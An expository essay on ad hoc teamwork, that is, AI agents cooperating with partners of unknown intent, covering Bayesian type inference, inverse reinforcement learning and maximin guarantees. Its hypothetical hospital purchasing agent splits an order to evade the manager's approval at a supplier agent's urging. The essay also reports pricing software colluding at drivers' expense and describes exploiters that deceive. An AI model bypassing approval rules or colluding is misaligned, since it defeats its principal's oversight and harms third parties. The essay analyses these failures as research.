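# Staying aligned while cooperating with unfamiliar AI agents of unknown intent

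## The problem of cooperating with an agent whose aims are unknown

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that collaborates well with partners it has never met, without prior coordination. An agent is a robot or computer program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A partner is any other agent it works with, whatever that agent's goals are. Researchers first posed the problem for robots, such as rescue robots that reach an earthquake site from different parts of the world. It now also applies to language-model agents, which are large language models that plan, use tools and act over many steps. These sometimes exchange messages with agents that another company built and runs.

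Each such agent acts for a person, group or organisation, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the agent's principal. Two agents with different principals can seldom read each other's instructions, so each must judge how capable the other is and how it tends to work from its messages and actions alone. The other's intent, meaning what it is trying to bring about, is harder to judge.

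### The 2010 challenge

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of how language models cooperate with unfamiliar agents, traces the idea to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005. Five years later, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed the formal challenge of building a single agent that works "efficiently and robustly" with teammates it did not know before, where every member of the team can do some of the work. They give the example of a cyclist who falls badly in a park abroad. Several strangers run to help. They do not all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, yet they must divide up the work at once. They need not worry about each other's motives, since everyone there wants the cyclist to live.

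Stone and colleagues also specified how to compare two candidates, a₀ and a₁. The tester draws a task d and then, from a pool of competent teammates, a team whose expected score on d reaches a set minimum. The tester removes one member at random, leaving an incomplete team B⁻, and lets each candidate in turn fill the gap. Candidate aᵢ receives the completed team's score, s({aᵢ} ∪ B⁻, d). After many rounds, the candidate with the larger total is the better ad hoc teammate. Neither candidate may reprogram its teammates. Each knows what sort of teammates the pool may contain, but not which ones it has joined.

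The obvious alternative is to train the whole team together. Designers of robot football teams do something similar with "locker room agreements", which set signals and positions before the match. Programs that learn together by trial and error develop such agreements without anyone writing them down, which causes problems when they have to work with agents they didn't train with.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without conferring. If they pick the same one, both receive its payoff; otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Two players who practise together will settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1.0 every time. Strangers cannot tell the nine apart, so if both choose among them at random, they match one time in nine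 and average about 0.11. They would do far better to pull the tenth lever and score 0.9. Self-play, the standard method of training a program with copies of itself, never finds that answer, because a program paired with its own copy scores more by settling on a 1-point lever.

The same thing happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and must rely on sparse hints from each other. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained by self-play averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partner, but 2.52 with agents that the same method had produced in separate runs. Agents from separate runs lacked a shared code for hints. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

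Language models can fail in this way too. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the experiment was small, but the copies failed because their habits were incompatible, and greater intelligence alone does not fix that. More capable models could ask each other which rule applies if they had time.

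Agents often cannot be trained together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of robots from different manufacturers, and adds that team members may come and go during the work.

### Shared rewards

The lever players, the Hanabi agents and the two drivers all had the same goal as their partners. Most researchers in the field design their experiments this way. Their agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, which means they adjust their behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, and the experimenter gives every member of the team the same reward. An agent is then uncertain only about its partner's skill or style, such as whether the partner is fast or slow, which task it takes first, or what its hints mean.

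The formal definition of ad hoc teamwork is wider than this. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it has no control over how its teammates are built, and the team is collaborative. "Collaborative" means that everyone has a common objective, though some may have further objectives of their own or even completely different rewards, so long as these do not conflict with the common task. A footballer in a pick-up match may be paid for each goal, and may dribble when a pass looks wiser, and still be trying to win. Elsewhere, the survey excludes only individual goals that are "purely adversarial" to the shared one. A buyer and a seller meet this looser condition but may not meet the stricter one, because they both want the sale to go through but want opposite things about the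 price.

The definition allows teammates to have different goals, but few researchers have studied that case. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, find that the "vast majority" of existing work assumes one reward shared by the agent and all its teammates, and that the teammates mostly differ in their style of play. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, still describe the problem as coordination "under shared rewards" and treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. They do so with good reason, to isolate the skill of adapting to a stranger from the record of play so far. Even on this narrower problem, the two learning methods they tested often scored below agents that acted at random.

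Hostile partners have received even less attention. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) report that earlier work in the field, with one exception, assumed full cooperation. They also point out that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner with low skill. A good teammate covers for an unskilled partner and gives it another chance, but a hostile partner can exploit this patience.

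The assumption that agents share goals matters most when they can communicate. If two agents want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the other can go along. Hammond and colleagues note that the first has no reason to lie and the second has no reason to deviate, which removes much of the coordination problem. When the partner's goals are in doubt, its announcement is only evidence of what it will do, and may be meant to deceive. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) lists as an open question how an AI managing a mixed team could quickly infer the "capabilities, reliability, and intent" of new teammates. Research on ad hoc teamwork has much to offer on inferring capabilities but little on inferring intent.

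### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a small hospital uses a language-model agent to order its supplies. The hospital is the agent's principal. The agent may compare quotes, exchange messages with sellers and place orders, but any order above $10,000 needs the purchasing manager's approval. One week the usual seller runs out of infusion sets. The agent finds another supplier, which has its own sales agent, and the two agents have never dealt with each other. The hospital's agent can read the other agent's messages and quotes, but it can't see the instructions the supplier gave that agent or inspect the supplier's warehouse.

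The hospital's agent might refuse to deal with a stranger. If the offer was honest, the hospital runs short or pays more for a rush delivery elsewhere. This failure is easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report about a deal that was never made. Taylor-Davies and colleagues call an agent "under-collaborative" when it passes over joint goals it could have reached with its partner. An agent whose only defence is suspicion will be under-collaborative much of the time.

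The agent might also be too trusting. The supplier's agent writes that 40 cases remain and that two other hospitals are asking for them, when the warehouse holds 4,000. The hospital's agent hurries, skips the comparison with other sellers and pays a fifth more than it had to. This is exploitation, which means that a partner gains at the expense of the agent or its principal by using the agent's willingness to cooperate, in this case its willingness to believe the stock figure.

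Now suppose that the stock figures are true and the price is fair. The order comes to $14,000 and needs approval from the manager, who is away until Monday. The supplier's agent suggests splitting it into two orders of $7,000, which need no approval, and offers 3 per cent off if both go through today. The hospital's agent agrees. The hospital saves $420 and gets the infusion sets before the weekend, and the supplier gets its sale. But the split bypasses the approval rule, and sellers whom the manager might have asked for a quote never hear of the order. This is recruitment into harm, in which a partner leads an agent to take part in conduct that its principal forbids or that injures third parties.

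People split orders to avoid spending limits long before software agents could do it for them. US government guidance for purchase-card holders, *14-5. Split Purchases*, prohibits intentionally breaking down a known requirement to stay within a purchase limit. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) examined 130 purchases at a veterans' hospital in Dublin, Georgia, and found that staff had split 23 of them to avoid a $3,000 limit on supplies (*Review of Alleged Irregular Use of Purchase Cards by VHA's Engineering Service*, 2017). A later VA OIG alert, *Spot and Report Purchase Card Fraud* (2025), lists repeated splitting of transactions with one vendor as a sign of fraud. Sellers can take part too. According to the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *State credit cards at university used to dodge purchasing rules, auditors find*, someone at a state university asked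 vendors of research and medical equipment to issue several invoices for a single purchase. In the hospital example, the seller's side suggests the split, and the buyer is a program that may not understand why the limit exists.

### Why a good payoff does not show good conduct

Recruitment differs in kind from refusal and exploitation. Let u be the score by which the hospital judges its agent, based on price and delivery time, and let w measure everything the hospital cares about, including its rules and its duties to others. Refusing an honest offer or believing a false stock figure lowers u, although the hospital may discover the second loss only when it learns what others paid. Splitting the order raises u but lowers w, so if the hospital checks only u, its agent will appear to have done well.

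The test Stone and colleagues proposed would go wrong here for the same reason. Suppose the tester scores each team by price and delivery time, and some teammates in the pool prefer to split orders. A candidate that agrees to split them will outscore one that waits for the manager. The test is fair in its own setting, where the team's score is by definition what everybody wants, but it was not meant to judge whether the team should do the task that way. A purely defensive rule, such as accepting only deals that leave the agent no worse off than it would be alone, would not help either, because the split order easily satisfies it.

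The hospital could correct its scoring by subtracting a large penalty for split orders, so that recruitment would count as a loss. This is sensible for rules that someone can state exactly, but the rule on splitting is less exact than it looks. Under the US guidance, the requirement is the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. Two orders of $7,000 are a violation if the buyer knew that morning that it needed $14,000 worth of goods, but they are proper if the second need arose after the first order had gone out. The invoices are identical in both cases. The guidance tells cardholders to check with a legal adviser when they are unsure. A hospital also has many other rules, most of which nobody has turned into a penalty.

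Recruitment also does not require a hostile partner. The supplier's agent may have been instructed only to close sales quickly, and it may have been truthful throughout. Knowing its intent perfectly would protect the hospital from false stock figures, but would not settle whether to accept the two invoices. To decide that, the hospital's agent has to consider the proposed act and its own principal's rules.

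Agents may collude, or cooperate at a third party's expense, without any of them proposing it. From 2017, German petrol stations widely adopted software that adjusts prices in response to competitors and other data. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations, and they take the results as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude at drivers' expense. A station owner who looked only at the margin would have seen no problem. The researchers inferred the collusion from prices, and it is hard to say in what sense such simple programs intended anything.

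Theory can establish, under stated assumptions, what an agent can learn about a partner and what outcome it can guarantee itself against that partner. Simulations can test the resulting methods on partners whose goals are known because the experimenter set them. Experiments with language-model agents show how particular systems respond to a partner's persuasion or bad example in a staged setting, while incidents show what agents have done in real use. Written rules and identity checks can settle what an agent may do and who is responsible for it, even when its intent remains hidden.

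## Theory: inferring a partner's type from its behaviour

The hospital's agent cannot read the supplier's instructions, but it can record what the supplier's agent tells it and check this against what arrives. Much of the theory of ad hoc teamwork builds on such records. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how its partner might behave, compares each with what the partner has done, and plans for the ones that have predicted it best. According to Mirsky and colleagues, the dominant way to make this comparison is Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in.

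Researchers call each hypothesis on the list a type. A type specifies how the partner acts after any history, and it may include the partner's goals. The idea goes back to John Harsanyi, who used types in 1967 to analyse games in which players have private information about themselves.

### Stochastic Bayesian games

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, combined Harsanyi's games with stochastic games, in which the players' actions move a shared environment from one state to the next. Their stochastic Bayesian game has these parts:

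- a set of states s, some of which end the game;
- a set of players, each with its own actions and its own possible types θ;
- for each player, a payoff u(s, a, θ), which depends on the state, on everybody's actions a and on the player's own type;
- for each player, a strategy π(H, b, θ), the probability that type θ chooses action b after the history H;
- the probability T(s, a, s′) that actions a lead from state s to state s′;
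- a probability distribution that assigns types to players.

In each round, every player learns only its own type. The players then act simultaneously, receive their payoffs and move to the next state. Because a strategy can depend on the whole history, a single type can describe a partner that learns, retaliates for past actions or waits for an opportunity.

The agent knows the game but not its partners' true types or how chance assigns them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination (HBA), fills the gap with a list of types that the user supplies and a prior P(θ), the probability of each type before any evidence. After the history H, it computes

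P(θ | H) = P(H | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(H | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the types on the list. P(H | θ) is a product with one factor per round, namely the probability that type θ would have taken the action the partner took. The result is the posterior, the agent's belief after the evidence. HBA then values each of its own actions a at

E(a) = Σ P(θ | H) · Σ π(H, b, θ) · Q(a, b),

summing over types θ and over the partner's possible actions b. Q(a, b) is the payoff now plus the discounted value of playing on as well as possible from the state that follows. HBA chooses the action with the highest E. Its view of the future includes the beliefs it will hold by then, so it also takes into account what an action would reveal about the partner. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the numbers of players, actions and states, and practical versions look only a few moves ahead or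 sample some of the possible futures.

The method does well when mistakes do little harm. In one of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's tests, three players had to collect eight items of food on a grid, and some items needed several players to lift them. HBA had four simple types on its list, none exactly right, but it still earned more than twice as much payoff per time step as three learning algorithms that used no types. At a public science exhibition, 186 visitors played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against HBA or a rival algorithm. In this game each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. HBA earned about as much for itself as the rival, and the two players' combined payoff was significantly higher because HBA led people towards mutual cooperation. The method can therefore work when interests partly conflict, at least when a betrayal loses the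 betrayed player only three points and another round follows.

### Ten truthful messages

Suppose the hospital's agent considers three types of supplier. An honest supplier's messages about stock, prices and delivery dates are true 95 per cent of the time, and the rest are mistakes. A crude exploiter lies whenever it helps, so only 60 per cent of its messages are true. A patient exploiter is as truthful as an honest supplier until the hospital prepays for a large order, and then keeps the money. The agent can check each small message afterwards, and the first ten turn out to be true.

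| Type | Prior | Chance that a small message is true | Posterior after ten true messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.977 |
| Crude exploiter | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Patient exploiter | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.022 |

The probability of ten true messages is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, from an honest supplier and 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.006, from a crude exploiter. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling to a total of 1 gives the last column. The agent has almost ruled out the crude exploiter. But an honest supplier and a patient exploiter were equally likely to send those messages, so the odds between them are still 45 to 1. The patient exploiter's probability has risen slightly, because rescaling gives it part of the probability that the crude exploiter lost.

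Suppose the agent now considers a large prepaid order that gains the hospital 1 if the supplier is honest and loses it L if the supplier is an exploiter of either kind. If p is the probability that the supplier is honest, the order's expected value is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). When L is 10, p must exceed 0.909. The order was worth −0.10 before the messages and is worth about +0.75 after them, so the messages change the agent's decision. When L is 100, p must exceed 0.990, and the order is worth about −1.28 even after the messages. More messages of the same sort will not help, because even an endless run of true ones could only raise p to 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978.

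Evidence distinguishes two types only when the agent's observations are more likely under one than the other. If two types act alike while the stakes are low, the odds between them stay the same however long the record grows. A lie can even mislead the agent about a patient exploiter. A single false message at the start would raise the probability of a crude exploiter from 8 to 41 per cent but lower that of a patient one from 2 to 1.3 per cent. An exploiter expecting a large prize may also be more careful than an honest supplier. If 99 per cent of its small messages were true, ten true messages would cut the odds favouring an honest supplier over this exploiter from 45 to 1 to about 30 to 1.

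### When beliefs become correct

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) extends a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer (1993) to give conditions under which the agent's predictions become accurate. The partner's true type must be on the list, every type on the list must start with a probability above zero, and the partner must never change type. The probabilities that HBA assigns to future play then eventually become arbitrarily close to the true ones.

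An agent can predict its partner correctly without ever learning the partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a partner that cooperates if the agent cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defected, the partner switches to permanent defection with probability λ. The partner has two possible types, one with a λ of 0.1 and the other with a λ of 0.5. An agent that always cooperates sees the same behaviour from both types. An agent that defects and triggers permanent defection still cannot be certain of the partner's type, because either type might have responded that way.

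The theorem also holds for the patient exploiter, but it gives the hospital little protection. If the hospital never places a large order, the two types never act differently, so its predictions are correct. If it does place one, its beliefs become correct only after it has lost the money. Albrecht and colleagues prove only what happens in the long run, and leave error bounds for a limited number of rounds to future work.

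The condition that the partner keeps one type is also doubtful in practice, since a supplier can rewrite its sales agent's instructions overnight. If the partner takes one action that a type gave zero probability, the product rule eliminates that type for good, even if the partner later switches to it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore proposed adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them, with more weight on recent rounds. This helped when partners changed type during the foraging game, but in the hospital's case summing would slow learning badly. Ten true messages would leave the three types in the same proportions as a single one, with the crude exploiter still at about 5 per cent. Albrecht and colleagues proved that an unweighted sum learns the right distribution if, in the long run, the types stop choosing the same actions and stop acting at random, but honest and dishonest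 suppliers send much the same messages most of the time.

The requirement of a positive prior can fail even when no type is deliberately excluded. An agent that doesn't know how often a supplier tells the truth might spread its belief evenly over all rates between 0 and 1, which gives each exact rate a probability of zero. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) gives an example in which the convergence theorem fails for this reason. Methods that estimate the unknown number directly still find its correct value in that example.

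### The influence of the prior

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the choice of prior still matters as evidence accumulates, comparing ten ways of computing a prior in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. In each run HBA had ten types on its list, including the true one, and it often identified the true type within three to five rounds. The prior still made a significant difference to payoffs, in some cases over thousands of rounds. It changed HBA's first few actions, and the partner adapted to those actions, which changed the rest of the game. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect and sometimes increased it.

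Some priors had consistent effects. One that gave more weight to types against which HBA would earn a lot raised HBA's own payoffs. Another that favoured types that would themselves do well raised the partner's payoffs, the total and the fairness of the split. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that a program could compute the prior, so the user would not have to choose it. Such a prior contains no information about how common each type is, though computing it may be good advice for games in which each outcome is worth between 1 and 4 points and a wrong guess soon shows. It depends on the payoffs each type would produce over the first few rounds, five in their study, and an honest supplier and a patient exploiter produce the same payoffs over five small orders.

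The prior determines whether the hospital's large order is worth placing. If the agent had started with 0.2 per cent for the patient exploiter instead of 2 per cent, and given the difference to the honest type, the order with a possible loss of 100 would be worth +0.69 after the same ten messages instead of −1.28. The agent cannot tell from the messages which starting figure was right. A uniform prior, which Mirsky and colleagues report is a common choice, does not solve this. Starting with a third for each type, the agent would end up giving the honest and patient types almost equal probability. It would then value even the order with a possible loss of 10 at about −4.5 and turn away nearly every honest supplier. A better figure has to come from outside the conversation, for instance from other buyers' experience with large orders.

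### Types missing from the list

A posterior compares only the types on the list, so its probabilities add up to 1 even if every type is wrong. Suppose a supplier is honest, but its stock database updates only every other hour, so its messages alternate between true and false. After ten messages, the hospital's agent would give the crude exploiter a probability above 99 per cent, mistaking a software fault for malice.

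Wrong types can also make an agent fail repeatedly while it keeps expecting to succeed on the next move. In another example by Albrecht and colleagues, the agent must choose the same action as its partner, which plays left, right, left, right. The only type on the agent's list plays right, left, right, left, so the agent picks the wrong side every time. A less extreme list can be harmless, as in the foraging test, where the four simple types were close enough to the truth.

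To detect a bad list, Albrecht and colleagues devised a statistical test that runs during the interaction. The agent takes one hypothesis, which may be a single type or its whole current mixture of beliefs, and uses it to simulate what the partner might have done at each step. It scores how well the real and simulated records fit the hypothesis and takes the difference. It then simulates more records, usually 50, to learn how large such differences tend to be when the hypothesis is true. If the observed difference has a p-value below 0.01, the agent rejects the hypothesis. It can then try other types or fall back on a maximin strategy, which secures the best result it can guarantee whatever the partner does. Given a long enough record, the test could reveal the mistake about the faulty database, because 50 per cent of that supplier's messages are true, compared with 60 per cent of a crude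 exploiter's.

Against partners that ignored the agent and acted at random, the test was nearly always right under most scoring methods. It did less well with partners that reacted to the agent. It generally accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed results rejecting wrong ones, which Albrecht and colleagues attributed to a lack of probing. Some partners followed decision trees, in which each branch is a response to something the agent has done, so the agent saw only the branches its own choices led to. When the researchers made the agent act at random, the test rejected more wrong hypotheses, though it still missed many for partners controlled by neural networks. A patient exploiter's response to a large order is one such unseen branch. Until the hospital places a large order, the hypothesis that the supplier is honest fits the record perfectly, so the test has no grounds to reject it.

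A longer list helps only with types that somebody has thought of or met before. Learned models such as PLASTIC and LIAM don't need an expert to imagine the types, but they still take them from past partners. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to recognise teams from a partial view of the environment, without seeing their actions, but the method is limited to teams it has encountered before.

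Grouping different partners into one type can hide which action works best. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pet boarder who tries two treatments on cats. Customers are pleased 600 times in 1,000 with the first and 500 times in 1,000 with the second, so the boarder adopts the first for all cats. Yet the second works better for both kittens and adult cats, which can happen if kittens are easier to please and most of them got the first treatment. A buyer that treats all suppliers as one type could make the same mistake about prepayment if it had offered it mostly to firms that were reliable anyway. More data of the same kind would not correct the error.

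### Many goals fit the same actions

The three suppliers differ in what they want as well as in how they act. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goals directly from its behaviour, by looking for the reward function, a numerical statement of those goals, that the behaviour would maximise. But even perfect information about an agent's best behaviour does not determine its reward, a basic obstacle that Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 and that *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) restates.

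Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons why behaviour may not reveal an agent's goal. An agent that values every outcome equally may do anything, so any behaviour is compatible with indifference. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 also lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because their relative spacing is the same. Amin and Singh regard these two ambiguities as largely superficial. They consider the third, experimental unidentifiability, more serious. It occurs when two different goals recommend the same behaviour in the environment observed but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a supplier may tell the truth about small orders because it values fair dealing, because it wants repeat business, or because it is waiting to cheat on a single large prepayment.

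An agent that only needs to predict the next small message can ignore the differences between these goals, since they all lead to the same prediction. The differences matter when the situation changes, which is also when the hospital has the most at risk.

A partner's type is harder to infer when the partner cares about how others fare. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the same behaviour may come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. They model each agent's reward as its own interest plus λ times the average interest of the others. A λ of 1 means the agent values the others' welfare as much as its own, 0 that it ignores them, and −1 that it wants to hurt them as much as to benefit itself. They prove that watching a single group leaves the agents' own interests ambiguous, even to an observer who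 knows every λ. Watching each agent in two groups whose members behave differently enough can remove the ambiguity, apart from a constant.

That result suggests asking how the supplier treats its other customers. But the proof assumes that the agents know one another's interests and that each has the same λ towards everybody. A supplier that is honest with large hospital chains but cheats small hospitals violates the second assumption. More generally, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives precise conditions under which an observer with the wrong model of how behaviour follows from goals will infer a faulty reward. For example, an observer who assumes that a supplier never errs will take a mistake for a sign of what the supplier wants.

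### Tests, deposits and smaller losses

If the hospital cannot infer the supplier's goal from small orders, it could vary the situation. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose environments freely can recover a reward as fully as is possible in principle, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. If the observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best plan. Suppose the hospital places medium-sized trial orders on which it would lose 10 if betrayed, and that a patient exploiter would betray it half the time. The order with a possible loss of 100 is worth about −0.11 after one successful trial and about +0.44 after two, so two successful trials are enough to justify placing it.

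The proof assumes that the observed agent does what is best for its true reward in each environment, without considering what it could gain after the test. A supplier that recognises a trial order, or waits for the biggest order before cheating, will pass every trial, and the odds will stay at 45 to 1. A trial realistic enough to tempt such a supplier puts nearly as much at risk as a real order.

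A costly signal, an act that is a small burden for an honest partner and a large one for a dishonest partner, might separate the types without a trial. The hospital could ask for a deposit that the supplier forfeits if the goods do not arrive. If 90 per cent of honest suppliers but only 10 per cent of exploiters would agree, a supplier's agreement raises the odds that it is honest rather than a patient exploiter from 45 to 1 to 405 to 1. The order with a possible loss of 100 is then worth about +0.74, even before counting the deposit as compensation. Ten more polite messages would not have changed the odds, because an exploiter can be polite as easily as an honest supplier can. But the deposit has to exceed what the exploiter stands to gain, or the exploiter will pay it too. Small honest firms may be unable to afford a deposit that large, and someone both sides trust has to hold the money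 and decide whether the goods arrived.

The hospital can also arrange the deal so that its beliefs matter less. If it pays on delivery and would lose only half as much from a betrayal as it would gain from an honest deal, the order is worth placing whenever the probability of honesty exceeds one third. With any of the priors above, the probability exceeds one third after ten true messages. Some suppliers will charge more for such terms or refuse them, and no payment schedule can undo harms such as a leak of patients' records.

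Reducing an agent's losses also does not stop a partner from recruiting it into harm. If the payoff HBA maximises covers only price and delivery, HBA will accept the split invoices whatever type of supplier proposes them.

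## Theory: guarantees against the worst partner and their limits

A maximin strategy needs no belief about the partner, so an agent can still use it when every type on its list has failed. The average payoff it guarantees is the agent's security value:

v = max min E[u(π, φ)].

Here u is the agent's payoff, π ranges over the agent's strategies, including random mixtures of actions, and φ ranges over the partner's strategies. For each of its own strategies, the agent finds the lowest average payoff any partner could cause, then picks the strategy for which that payoff is highest.

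### The cost of playing safe

Suppose the hospital and a supplier must each decide whether to rely on the other or hedge. The hospital relies on the supplier by dropping its other sources, and the supplier relies on the hospital by reserving stock for it. The payoffs below, with the hospital's first, are from the Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust. This version is the one used in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021).

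| | Supplier relies | Supplier hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital relies | 1, 1 | 0, 3/4 |
| Hospital hedges | 3/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The hospital may get 0 if it relies on the supplier, but it gets at least 1/4 if it hedges. Any random mixture of the two has a lower minimum, so the hospital's security value is 1/4. When both sides play for that value, each earns 1/4 a round instead of 1. The security value works better as a minimum than as a goal, because neither side sees any sign that the other would have cooperated, and the loss can go on indefinitely.

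### A floor combined with higher aims

Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed requirements for an agent that plays a known game many times. After enough rounds, and with high probability, its average payoff should meet these conditions:

- Targeted optimality: against any partner from a class that the designer has chosen, the agent earns within ε of the best possible response to that partner.
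- Compatibility: with a copy of itself, it earns within ε of what it would get in some efficient Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, and it is efficient if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
- Safety: against anyone at all, it earns within ε of its security value.

The algorithm starts by "bullying", committing to the strategy that does best if the partner adapts to it. After a trial period, it keeps bullying if that has worked, or plays a best response if the partner seems to choose its actions from one fixed distribution. Otherwise it responds to the partner's recent moves. Whenever its average payoff drops too far below the security value, it plays maximin for a while.

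Powers and Shoham proved that the algorithm meets all the conditions when the target class is partners that draw their actions from a fixed distribution. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) extends the approach to partners that react to a limited number of recent rounds.

The proof requires a number of rounds proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the largest possible difference between payoffs and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If one order could cost the hospital a hundred times more than usual, b would be about a hundred times larger, and the guarantee would need about a million times as many rounds. A guarantee about long-run averages is therefore little use against the patient exploiter, which cheats once on a large order. Powers and Shoham's tests ran for 200,000 rounds, far more than the number of orders a small hospital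 will place with one supplier.

Safety also permits a good deal of exploitation. In the game of Chicken, each player dares or yields. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both dare, each gets nothing. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Against a partner that always dares, the best response is to yield and get 1, which is also the security value. An agent can thus satisfy both targeted optimality and safety while its partner takes four fifths of the total in every round. Powers and Shoham report that their algorithm gives way to a bully in games like this.

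*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) adds the requirement that a partner should have no incentive to use a strategy that keeps the agent below a fair payoff. Its algorithm looks for the best response to several classes of partner, but punishes a partner when there is evidence of exploitation. The designer has to decide what counts as fair, because the payoffs alone do not determine it.

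### Risking only what an opponent has given away

An agent would like to profit from its belief about its partner without depending on that belief being right. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows the tradeoff in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the stake is 1 and the opponent always shows heads or always shows tails. A player that fully trusts its belief gets the best possible result if the belief is right, but falls 2 short of the best result if it is wrong. A player that ignores its belief and chooses at random falls 1 short either way. With partial trust, reducing the shortfall in one case increases it in the other by the same amount, so the two still add up to 2.

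In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) proposed limiting how far a strategy's worst average result can fall below the security value. They called a strategy ε-safe if this shortfall is at most ε, and they adjusted ε during play. But their proof of safety holds only as the length of the game approaches infinity.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives a method for maintaining the guarantee over a fixed number of rounds in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that exploiting an opponent always puts the security value, v, at risk, but then disproved this. In their method, the agent keeps a running total, k, of what it has gained from its opponent's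 mistakes, starting at 0. After each round, it adds the average payoff of its strategy against what the opponent did, minus v. It may then use any strategy whose worst-case payoff is no more than k below v.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the tally works. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, the security value is 0, and choosing each move with equal probability guarantees it on average. Every reply to this strategy also averages 0, so even an opponent that always plays rock gives the agent no expected gain. If the agent happens to beat rock with paper, the win is luck and k stays at 0.

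Now suppose the opponent has a fourth option, a fumble that loses 1 whatever the agent does. One fumble raises k to 1. If the agent suspects that its opponent favours rock, it can then play paper for certain, because it loses only 1 to the worst reply, scissors. If the opponent plays rock, k rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, k returns to 0 and the agent goes back to playing at random, having lost only what it gained from the fumble.

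The method requires an agent to know its worst case exactly, which is possible only in fairly small games. Jeary and Turrini note that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so poker programs use approximate strategies. Jeary and Turrini adapt the method by replacing the true security value with the worst-case payoff of the program's existing strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) still covers only games that a solver can analyse completely. It points out that when an agent relies on a learned model of its opponent, its exposure is whatever the model implies. Nobody can draw up a complete game tree for two purchasing agents that negotiate in ordinary language.

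### Outside zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the security value is also the most an agent can expect against a perfect opponent, so an agent that plays for it gives up nothing unless the opponent errs. Whatever the opponent loses by erring, the agent gains. Neither is true of the hospital and its supplier. Each has a security value of 1/4, although both could get 1, and if the hospital relies on the supplier and the supplier forgets to reserve stock, both lose.

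*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the repeated-game guarantee as applying to two-player zero-sum games and proposes a different approach for other games. In this approach, the agent assumes that its partner does the worst possible thing with some probability and otherwise acts rationally. Choosing that probability presents the same difficulty as choosing a prior.

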